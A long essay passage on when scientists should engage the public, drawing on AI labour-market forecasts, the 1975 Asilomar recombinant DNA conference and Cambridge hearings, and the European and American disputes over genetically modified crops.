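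Users of Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* enter how capable they expect AI to be and how widely they expect people to use it, and the results depend heavily on these assumptions. In the milder scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range. In the extreme ones, growth is faster than at any time in history, and knowledge workers face worse pay and prospects. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that some economists, including Ben Moll, doubt that growth will be that fast.

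### Jobs so far

Neither side can yet point to a decisive change in the labour market. At a public discussion at Harvard in September 2026, McCrory, who co-wrote the expectations survey, explained why American unemployment was still about 4.1 per cent despite rapid progress in AI. According to Zhao Ying's report of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, McCrory said that companies have to reorganise their data and their work before they benefit from AI, and that at first this costs more than it saves. This explanation is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. McCrory still thought that present models, used as people already use them, could eventually add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

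The clearest signs of disruption are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that this group's employment was 19 per cent below that of its peers, but they found no widespread displacement. It remains unclear whether AI is the cause. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline but no link between it and whether a firm had adopted AI.

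At the fifteen largest technology companies, people with a year's experience or less made up 15 per cent of new hires in 2023 and about 7 per cent when FRI asked in late 2025. The median LEAP expert expected the share to stay near 7 per cent until 2040. Some panellists blamed AI for the decline, and others thought the wider economy explained it.

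## Recombinant DNA: the 1975 Asilomar conference and the Cambridge hearings

The evidence on when scientists should start talking to the public, which even perfect forecasts of AI's effects wouldn't settle, comes from older technologies, beginning with recombinant DNA, which Berg himself worked on. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often from different species. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the DNA each time it divides and can make the substance the DNA codes for. Drug companies now produce insulin this way.

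In the 1970s biologists worried that bacteria carrying recombinant DNA might spread disease. The biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues invited experts to Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules. The following year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked a board of local residents whether rules like these were good enough.

### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

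In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. It also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A graduate student, Janet Mertz, described the plan at a course in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that if the virus could cause cancer in people, escaped bacteria might carry its genes from one person's gut to another's. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the dispute that followed.

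The worry became more general in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces it cuts can join, whatever species they come from. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and published their request. The Academy put Berg in charge.

In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone complied, although nobody had a legal duty to. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the NIH, helped Berg organise the conference that followed.

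### Who was at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 150 leading molecular biologists, around 90 of them American. A few worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended, and several lawyers spoke. Nobody represented the general public. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, was concerned that there were no ecologists.

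Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate this research wisely by themselves. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies of the letter on the third morning but never formally discussed it.

That evening, lawyers explained who might be liable if an experiment injured someone, and warned that government would insist on a role. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants voted on it at lunchtime the next day. Only four or five opposed it. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the call for a pause but now wanted it to end without such detailed restrictions. Stanley Cohen objected that he could not support a text without seeing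 its wording.

### Precautions that matched the risk

The participants agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. They described four levels of precautions, each adding to the one before.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking up liquids by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
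| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

The scientists at Asilomar put off the most dangerous experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins. At the conference, the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the use of weakened bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory. These bacteria made safety less dependent on everyone following procedures, because they will do little harm if someone spills them.

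The day after the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which set levels of physical containment from P1 to P4 but did not bind private companies.

The participants had expected to revise the rules as they learned more. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and at the end of 1978 the NIH substantially relaxed its requirements. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Scientists had done millions of them without documented harm to public health.

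### What the organisers left out

Berg and Singer say they deliberately kept the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were speculative and not imminent. Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of what the episode might teach people who work on AI risk, that the organisers also excluded military uses. The conference did not debate commercial use either.

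In 1975 it was reasonable to dismiss a discussion of engineered people as guesswork, but not a discussion of commerce. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Matthew Cobb (2025), a historian of genetic engineering, recounts that a few weeks before the conference Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and another Californian university had secretly sought to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked self-serving if this had become known. The Soviet Union had also recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, though a session on weapons would have been very unlikely to reveal it. Members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme.

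Some members of the public already wanted a wider discussion. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, quotes a letter that Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent to Berg that February. Quade reminded Berg that prominent scientists had urged the public to discuss the moral and political implications of genetic engineering, and he asked for answers. After the conference, the American debate turned instead to laboratory accidents and who should regulate the research.

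### The Cambridge hearings

In February 1976 Harvard placed a brief classified advertisement in a local newspaper for a public meeting about renovating a laboratory. The advertisement did not mention recombinant DNA, although Harvard wanted the laboratory for such research at P3, the second-highest containment level. Few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how scientists who thought the work unsafe then invited a city councillor to observe Harvard's internal review. In June a newspaper story headed "Biohazards at Harvard" reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

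Vellucci had fought Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. He called a hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), shows him telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know the scientists' abbreviations.

The experts at Asilomar had considered how to contain the organisms, but Vellucci asked why anyone should work with them in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. When a Harvard biochemist gave assurances of safety, Vellucci recalled finding millions of dead fish in the Charles River one morning as a boy. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the research were happening in his own town, and the dean admitted that he would sympathise with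 the mayor.

In July the council voted five to four for a three-month pause on work at P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also voted to establish the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

### A board of residents

The city manager explained in a letter to the council how he had chosen the board (Sullivan, 1976). He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among them, so it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

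Sullivan instead appointed nine residents, including a nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, a structural engineer and a businessman who was a former mayor. Some members already had a connection to the subject. The city's health commissioner was the first chairman, another member was a specialist in infectious diseases, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, sympathised with Science for the People.

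The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, question the universities' safety committees and ask for laboratory plans. It met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. Scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their experiments to the members. The members also heard debates between supporters of rival safety rules.

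In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The council adopted the recommendations in February. The ordinance banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge also required that laboratory technicians sit on those committees and that workers receive safety training.

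The board thought its members' distance from science was an advantage, because they felt no particular sympathy for researchers who might lose grants. But it interpreted its task almost as narrowly as the organisers of Asilomar had, and set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering.

Few of the people who had fought over the laboratory were pleased. Dalton wrote in *DNA, Eventually*, for Harvard's student newspaper, that when the board reported, only its chairman had real reason to be happy. The biologist George Wald still opposed the research, and Vellucci had wanted to extend the ban by 90 days but got only 30. David Baltimore of MIT, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready.

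### Biotechnology moves in

In 1980 an investor in the biotechnology firm Biogen suggested locating somewhere other than Cambridge, but the firm's American scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. One executive wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", and the firm's managers found the neighbouring cities harder to predict.

Even so, a former member of the review board who lived near Biogen's proposed site told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". Investigators found that many nearby buildings relied on leaky wooden sewers more than a century old. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste, accept inspections and pay for the city's oversight. In return it wanted a permit that the city would not reopen every year, because the company was about to spend millions of dollars on the building. The council passed the revised rules in 1981 by eight votes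 to one, with Vellucci against.

In 1982 Biogen applied to expand, and no residents came to object. That year Vellucci told the head of another company, the Genetics Institute, that he would attack the company at the public hearing but privately wanted it in Cambridge. The city had lost much of its manufacturing and needed jobs and tax revenue.

Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and by 2024 ninety of its communities had their own recombinant DNA rules. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry by making public opposition less of a risk for investors. Biogen's experience supports this, but its scientists' first reason for choosing Cambridge was the universities, so the rules may only have removed an obstacle.

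### Two verdicts on 1975

Berg and Singer regard the scientists' openness as a success. They argue that the effort to inform the public encouraged a responsible debate and produced a consensus for the measured approach many scientists favoured. Congress passed no restrictive law, and officials accepted strict rules that could be relaxed as evidence accumulated. The success was still uncomfortable, because some scientists had feared that the debate would cripple their research. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

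Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha reject Asilomar as a model in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argue that the scientists reduced the question to the risks they knew best, laboratory accidents, so everyone else had to defer to them. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Questions about farmers, patents and the release of organisms outdoors went unanswered and came up again in the later fight over genetically modified food.

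The Asilomar participants warned that large-scale use might cause serious problems, and they put off some experiments with more than ten litres of culture. Jasanoff and colleagues therefore exaggerate a little when they write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never came up, though the participants made no plan for dealing with the problems they warned about.

The two sides also measure success differently. Berg and Singer point to the absence of a national law, while Jasanoff and colleagues reply that scientists can avoid legislation without earning trust. Hurlbut (2025) goes further in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that self-regulation eventually "engendered reactive distrust". Establishing that would require separating the effect of the 1975 conference from the effects of what companies and regulators did afterwards.

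The Cambridge case partly supports each side. As the critics would expect, the scientists' rules did not satisfy the city until residents had examined and strengthened them. Yet after months of study, a board with few scientists accepted most of those rules and let the research go ahead.

### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited many groups that were missing in 1975, including social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and researchers from China and poorer countries. About a fifth of the participants were young researchers. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), one scientist said he had come to believe that researchers alone should not decide how science moves forward. He doubted that a meeting like the one in 1975 could happen again, because the tools were now cheap and widespread.

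The larger and more varied group found it harder to agree. It could not adopt a position on each of its five themes, so participants drafted separate "entreaties" and published the 27 that at least a tenth of them endorsed. In Cambridge, however, a varied group had been able to reach a decision when it had one specific question and several months. According to Cobb, despite the wide guest list, the meeting hardly discussed engineered human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had explicitly raised the virus experiments.

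One scientist offered to drink a mixture containing his synthetic microbe to show that it was safe, much as a colleague in 1975 had reported swallowing an engineered one.

Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialised, and thinks it is already too late to do much about AI. Cambridge is a small exception, since it negotiated with Biogen when money was already at stake and still got the company to sterilise its waste, allow inspections and pay fees.

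### Cambridge and its neighbours

Cambridge is close to a fair test of Berg's claim. The hearings began before most residents had an opinion about recombinant DNA, drew crowds and newspaper coverage, and led to a law. Two neighbouring cities, Somerville and Boston, passed no rules in the 1970s and considered regulation only when the Genetics Institute arrived.

In early 1981, about 200 people came to a meeting to discuss the company's plans for Somerville. Its founder, Mark Ptashne, said he was willing to swallow anything the laboratory made, but this did not persuade them. An alderman asked the scientists how they thought Somerville residents felt about research that had frightened experts only five years earlier. The city refused a permit, and the company left. When it tried Boston, hundreds of residents came to question it. A year later, Biogen's expansion in Cambridge met no opposition.

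Berg would predict this pattern, but there are other explanations. Residents of Cambridge had been frightened as recently as 1980, so Biogen's concessions may have mattered more than the early start. People near the Boston site were already fighting a power station and had reason to distrust a new facility nearby. An empty public gallery doesn't show that people have open minds, since they may have lost interest or given up.

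The alderman's question also points to a risk of warning the public early. Scientists announced their fears in 1974, before they knew whether the danger was real, and people in Somerville remembered the warning better than the later reassurances.

The main difficulty is that the feared harms never appeared. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the sewers. The bacteria were harmless, and the new plant opened the following year. If people had fallen ill, the trust built since 1976 would have been much harder to maintain. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 the fear of escaped germs had disappeared, and most Americans lived in places that had never appointed a review board. The technology's safety might therefore have calmed Cambridge even without a board.

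## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

The fear of recombinant DNA faded as years passed without the expected accidents. The dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops didn't fade in the same way, although these crops also have a long safety record. In *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, Quemada (2022) lists scientific bodies that consider food from the approved crops safe, including the World Health Organization, the Royal Society and the American Medical Association. By 2018, farmers in 26 countries were growing GM crops on 192 million hectares. Farmers in the European Union grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, and only in Spain and Portugal.

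Berg was referring to this dispute when he spoke of entrenched sides in 2009. He did not say when the sides formed or how many people belonged to them, and his advice about timing depends on both.

### How British opinion turned

The first GM food in British shops caused little trouble. In February 1996, the supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling paste made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cheaper than ordinary paste, and sold well. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, a course on science and the public, describes the arrival of this paste and of a GM cheese as relatively uncontroversial.

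A month later, the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, most likely because of BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had told people for years that British beef was safe.

The first American GM soya beans reached Europe that autumn. The American company Monsanto had altered the beans to survive its weedkiller, which made weeding easier for farmers but offered shoppers no noticeable benefit. Exporters had mixed them with conventional beans, and many processed foods contain soya, so manufacturers could not tell customers which products contained the GM kind. Shoppers therefore could not choose whether to buy GM soya in the way they had been able to choose whether to buy the tomato paste.

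Ipsos' *GM Food* brings together polls by the company MORI that show how quickly British opinion formed. In December 1996, 50 per cent of the public already opposed GM food and 31 per cent supported it. By June 1998, opposition had reached 58 per cent. The campaign groups Greenpeace and GeneWatch commissioned these two polls, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The best-known episode of the dispute came after both polls. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. His institute suspended him within days. The Royal Society reviewed the data in 1999 and judged the work too flawed to support any conclusion, though the medical journal *The Lancet* later published part of it. A majority already opposed GM food, but the affair probably deepened distrust.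 People who remembered BSE had seen an official institute suspend a scientist who raised an alarm about food, and criticism of his experiments did not address that concern.

Shops reacted before governments did. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the larger supermarkets followed in 1999. The GM tomato paste also went off sale. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until 2004, a de facto moratorium that held because enough governments refused to support approvals. The news site edie reported that the British government and the industry also agreed on a voluntary pause in commercial planting.

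### The quieter American path

American regulators decided in 1992 that a GM food needed no special label unless it differed in some important way from the ordinary version. Farmers adopted the new crops quickly, and by 2020 GM varieties covered 92 per cent of US maize land and 94 per cent of soya land. Most of the harvest became animal feed, oil or sweetener, so shoppers rarely saw anything they would recognise as a GM food.

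There was no general revolt against GM foods in the United States, but many Americans doubted their safety. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in 2019 and 2020, 38 per cent said GM foods were unsafe to eat, 27 per cent said they were safe, and most of the rest said they didn't know enough to judge. Some people may not have objected because they didn't know what was in their food. The Conversation's *GM debate will never be resolved unless the public is consulted properly* reports that many city dwellers in Brazil did not know they were eating GM food and felt betrayed when researchers told them.

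Experts disagreed about how divided Americans were. Dan Kahan argued at a workshop, summarised in the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015), that small groups of passionate campaigners were not evidence of a split in the wider public. He said that people who attend such workshops work among campaigners and may overestimate how many other people care. Dietram Scheufele, who also studies science communication, replied that opposition in some places was intense and included threats to people and property.

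American campaigners mostly fought over labels on genetically modified food. In 2012 Californians voted on whether to make them compulsory. Food and seed companies spent more than $40 million opposing the measure, and it lost by about 51 per cent to 49. Vermont then passed its own labelling law, which took effect in July 2016. Later that month, a federal law overrode it with a national rule that let companies put the information behind a scannable code. The rule became compulsory in 2022.

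### GM Nation?

In Britain, an advisory committee recommended an independent public debate on GM crops, and Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed to one in May 2002. The debate, called GM Nation?, took place in June and July 2003, alongside a review of the science and a study of the economic costs and benefits. Its official objective included telling the government about the range of public views, "particularly at the grass roots level", before it made its decision (quoted in Gaskell, 2004, *Science policy and society*).

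The organisers had little money or time. Eleven of the government's advisers called the planned budget of £250,000 "derisory", according to Hagan in *Public debate or PR stunt?* The government doubled the budget and extended the timetable, but Malcolm Grant, who chaired the debate, still felt he had run it "on empty". Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, said in an interview for the Open University's *GM* that the government had not wanted too many people to get involved.

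The design avoided a common fault of official consultations by letting ordinary people decide which questions mattered. The organisers held workshops with them before the debate began, and most of them were not involved in the issue. Participants raised choice, trust and uncertainty as well as safety. More than 1,000 people then attended six regional events, according to Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament. Councils, clubs and campaign groups followed with their own local meetings, using a booklet and a video from the organisers. The Independent's *Expert View* puts the total at 675 meetings, while other estimates range from 400 to 700.

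Anyone could also fill in a feedback form, on paper or online. It had thirteen multiple-choice questions about GM and asked people to say in their own words when, if ever, they would accept GM crops in Britain. The organisers received 36,557 completed forms. The campaign site GMWatch reprinted the official analysis of them in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). The replies were overwhelmingly hostile:

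- 54 per cent never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances.
- 86 per cent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food, and 8 per cent were happy with it.
- 93 per cent agreed that not enough was known about the long-term effects on health.
- 85 per cent thought GM crops would mainly benefit producers, not ordinary people.

The respondents were self-selected, and observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. Industry companies also accused campaigners of organising the replies. According to McCarthy, the companies claimed that a "cluster analysis" showed that campaign groups were behind nearly 80 per cent of the forms.

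The organisers had done their own cluster analysis, which groups people who gave similar answers. It put 47 per cent of respondents in a group "implacably opposed" to GM and 32 per cent in a group "somewhat opposed", a total of 79 per cent. The companies' figure may well come from adding these two groups. If so, it is poor evidence of a campaign, since people can give similar answers because they agree. The organisers also checked 200 of the written replies for copied text and found it in three.

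### The separate groups

To find out whether the people who came forward were typical, the organisers recruited 77 others for what they called the "narrow but deep" part of the debate. They excluded anyone who already knew a lot about GM or was involved in the controversy, and divided the 77 into ten groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject using whatever sources they liked.

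At the first meeting, these people were much less certain than those who had sent in forms. They worried about health and the environment but were more willing to believe that GM might do some good, and they often felt unable to give an opinion. By the second meeting, they more readily accepted some benefits, especially in medicine and for developing countries. They were also more worried about every commonly discussed risk, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term health effects. They wanted delay, tests and firm regulation, but did not share the unconditional opposition of many people at the open meetings.

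One of the official report's main messages was that the more people engage with GM, the harder their attitudes become. The forms can't support this, because people who already opposed GM had more reason to go to meetings. The 77 people in the groups are better evidence, since the organisers questioned them twice, but they are few and they chose their own reading. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, quotes the report's admission that most of them relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, without checking them. The groups show what happens when people investigate a controversy while it is going on, with campaigners and companies supplying much of the material, but not what the same people would have concluded from balanced information.

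On the forms, people also reported whether the debate had changed their minds. About three quarters said no, 15 per cent said a little and 4 per cent said a lot. But among people at their first GM meeting, 32 per cent had changed their minds at least a little. The forms had no question about which way people's views had changed.

### What the rest of the public thought

Independent researchers had access to the whole process. As soon as the debate ended, they commissioned MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people at home. Only 36 per cent opposed GM food and 13 per cent supported it. The largest group, 39 per cent, did neither. Ipsos lists these answers alongside those from earlier polls.

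| Date of poll | Support | Neither | Oppose | Don't know or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 31% | 16% | 50% | 3% |
| June 1998 | 22% | 15% | 58% | 5% |
| February 2003 | 14% | 25% | 56% | 5% |
| June 2003 | 14% | 33% | 46% | 7% |
| July to September 2003 | 13% | 39% | 36% | 11% |

Between February and September 2003, opposition fell by 20 percentage points, and strong opposition fell from 30 to 17 per cent. Almost none of this became support, as people moved into the middle or stopped giving an opinion. Part of the fall may come from the questionnaire, because respondents to the last survey answered questions about many other issues, and about what GM food brought to mind, before saying whether they supported it. Still, opposition that can drop this far in months, or in response to different questions, is not very firmly held.

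The researchers concluded that the debate had overestimated outright opposition, though they confirmed much of what it had found, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). In their survey, 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79 per cent wanted regulators independent of government, but 56 per cent thought GM crops could help people in developing countries. Many people evidently saw both sides and had not decided.

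Politicians sometimes treated the answers on the forms as the views of the public as a whole. In March 2004 the Conservative spokesman John Whittingdale told Parliament that the debate had shown that 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial GM crops.

### What the government did with the results

Beckett announced the government's decision in the same sitting (Hansard, 2004). Britain would oppose the growing of GM beet and oilseed rape as managed in recent farm trials, and would agree in principle to one GM maize, subject to conditions. She based the decision on scientific advisers' assessment of the trials, which had tested how the crops and their weedkillers affected wildlife. The debate's influence on the decision is harder to identify. Beckett said that people wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labels, and that the government's rules provided them.

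Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been if the government was going to ignore it. Beckett answered, correctly, that it had never been a referendum. Grant had said the same while touring the country to encourage people to take part. The government kept its promise to listen and reply in public. But many participants had suspected from the start that ministers had already decided, and a leaked cabinet committee minute, with its prediction that the public was "unlikely to be receptive", would not have reassured them.

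The company that owned the maize withdrew within weeks, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* reported, and no farmer has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since. Opponents got the result they wanted through the company's commercial decision rather than the debate.

Hardly anyone was satisfied with how the debate had gone. *Scientists complain GM debate was mishandled* (Radford, 2003) reports that more than 100 scientists wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, to complain that campaigners had taken over the meetings. A parliamentary committee led by David Curry called the debate "an opportunity missed". In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (Curry, 2003), the committee blamed the government for allowing far too little time and too little money. It also found that the science review, the economic study and the trial results had come out too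 late to inform the discussion, and that the debate had reached very few people who did not already have an opinion. The independent evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, thought the debate was innovative but seriously flawed.

GM Nation? was not a fair test of Berg's claim, because it came seven years after the soya arrived, missed most of the public and had little visible influence. Berg would have predicted its failure to settle the dispute, but so would someone who thinks that money or influence matters more than timing.

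### Was it the timing?

Other evidence on timing is not very favourable to Berg. The 1994 citizens' conference took place before British shops sold any GM food and didn't prevent the dispute, but it was small and had no influence.

The United States fits Berg's argument less well. American regulators and companies did no more than European ones to consult the public early on, and Americans also first ate GM soya without labels. Yet American supermarkets kept selling GM food and American farmers kept growing it. Late engagement therefore can't be enough on its own to cause a revolt like Europe's. It might be one cause, but only where something like BSE has already made people suspicious.

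Engagement would also have had to start before the public showed signs of concern. Half the British public opposed GM food by the end of 1996, within weeks of the first shipments of GM soya.

### Benefits and companies

Quemada says Europe also rejected GM crops because consumers could identify no benefit from them and because large companies developed them. The main GM crops either survive weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Both traits can save farmers money and work. But bread made with GM soya flour tastes the same as other bread and costs about the same, so consumers have no reason to accept even a very small risk.

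People seem to judge GM differently when they can see how it is useful. Beckett reminded Parliament that about a million people depended on GM insulin and that much vegetarian cheese was made using a GM process, and neither had caused a comparable dispute. Of the thirteen questions on the feedback forms, only the one about crops grown for medical use did not produce a majority hostile to GM.

The tomato paste complicates this explanation because it did offer a benefit, a lower price. People bought it until they became uneasy about GM food in general, and then the lower price was not enough to sustain sales.

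Distrust may explain why. Participants in GM Nation? often accepted that the technology could help poor countries but doubted that the companies would use it that way. They also mentioned BSE, from which they had concluded that governments may lack the knowledge to decide well and can be too close to producers. People who reason like this believe a promised benefit only as far as they trust the company or minister promising it.

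The same companies offered the same crops to Americans, so neither explanation accounts for the difference between the continents. Europeans and Americans differed in how much they trusted their regulators after BSE, and in whether shops gave them an alternative. Once the big British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients, shoppers could avoid them at no cost, and a rival that brought them back would have risked losing customers for very little gain. This alone could have kept GM food off the shelves long after most people had stopped thinking about it.

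### Moral conviction

Better products or more honest companies would not win over opponents who think GM is wrong in itself. The psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin looked for such people in a 2016 study, *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*. They surveyed more than 800 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and income, and found that 64 per cent opposed GM. Of those opponents, 71 per cent, or 45 per cent of the whole sample, also agreed that GM should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks.

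These "absolute" opponents were more easily disgusted in general than other people, and more disgusted at the thought of someone eating GM food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for how people judged the risks and benefits. *Rationalizing the GMO Debate* describes other intuitions that may contribute to opposition, such as that each species has a fixed essence or that nature has purposes scientists should not disturb.

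If nearly half of Americans really think this way, most efforts at persuasion are pointless. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of attitudes to gene editing, compares such opposition to a "taboo trade-off", where people refuse to weigh one thing against another at all. Most voters would react like this if someone offered to buy their vote, and a higher offer would only offend them more.

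But people can agree with an absolute statement in a survey without giving anything up. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who called a value absolute often made exceptions when they considered specific cases with a tiny harm and a large benefit. A person who ticks "prohibit it whatever the benefits" may be thinking of maize and not of insulin. Edward Royzman and colleagues also argued in 2017 that Scott, Inbar and Rozin had not measured disgust properly.

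The 45 per cent figure is also a poor guide to what people do. It comes from the United States, where GM crops cover most of the maize and soya fields. In Britain, where nobody grows them, only 17 per cent of the public strongly opposed GM food in the summer of 2003. The two surveys asked different questions, but it would be very odd if moral conviction kept GM crops out of Europe when it seems so common in the United States.

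### Lack of knowledge

In Pew's 2014 surveys, 88 per cent of members of a large American scientific society said that GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. This 51-point gap was the widest of any issue in the study. Many scientists conclude, in line with the deficit model, that the public doesn't understand the science.

The strongest opponents of GM foods tend to know less science. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues, including Scott, Inbar and Rozin, asked a representative sample of about 500 Americans how strongly they opposed GM foods and how well they thought they understood them. Participants then answered true-or-false questions on science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM foods, the better they thought they understood them and the worse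 they did on the test. The researchers found a similar pattern in further samples from the United States, France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

People who think they already understand a subject have little reason to listen to an explanation, so overconfidence could help keep opinions fixed. But the study measured everyone only once, so it can't show whether ignorance leads to opposition. The test also measured only scientific knowledge, so it would miss what someone who opposes GM crops because of seed patents might know about patents, even if they are wrong about genes.

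In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019), Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands and found that knowledge of GM technology predicted attitudes to GM food better than general scientific knowledge or demographics did. They then gave more than 200 American undergraduates five weeks of lessons on how GM technology works. The students came to see GM foods as less risky and became more willing to eat them.

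In GM Nation?, by contrast, people became more worried as they learned more, probably because they learned different things. McPhetres and colleagues taught students how scientists move a gene and what it then does, which may remove a fear that GM food is contaminated. The 77 people in Britain found out for themselves who owned the technology, which studies were in dispute and how little long-term testing anyone had done. Someone who learned both sets of facts could end up less afraid of eating GM food and more worried about who controls it.

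Undergraduates are also easier to teach than the public, because they are young and used to lessons, and few of them have campaigned about food. The study is good evidence that knowledge can change some minds, so critics of the deficit model go too far if they say that information makes no difference. But it is weak evidence that a public information campaign would have ended the dispute in Britain, because the people with the firmest views would have had to accept lessons from institutions they distrusted.

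### Vermont's labels

Many scientists and companies opposed compulsory labels because they expected shoppers to read them as warnings. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk used Vermont's law to test this in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), which drew on surveys of about 7,800 people in Vermont and the rest of the country between 2014 and 2017.

Kolodinsky and Lusk compared the change in opposition to GM food in Vermont with the change in other states. If opposition had fallen by two points in Vermont after the labels arrived but risen by three points elsewhere, for example, they would have estimated that the labels reduced it by five points. This method removes the effect of national news, which should influence people everywhere. They found that the labels had reduced opposition by 19 per cent.

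The result comes from one small state, where the law was in force for less than a month before Congress overrode it. Some large companies had also begun to label their products nationwide, which weakens the comparison. But the fears about warning labels look wrong, at least in Vermont. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give people a sense of control, and that people worry less about a risk they can avoid.

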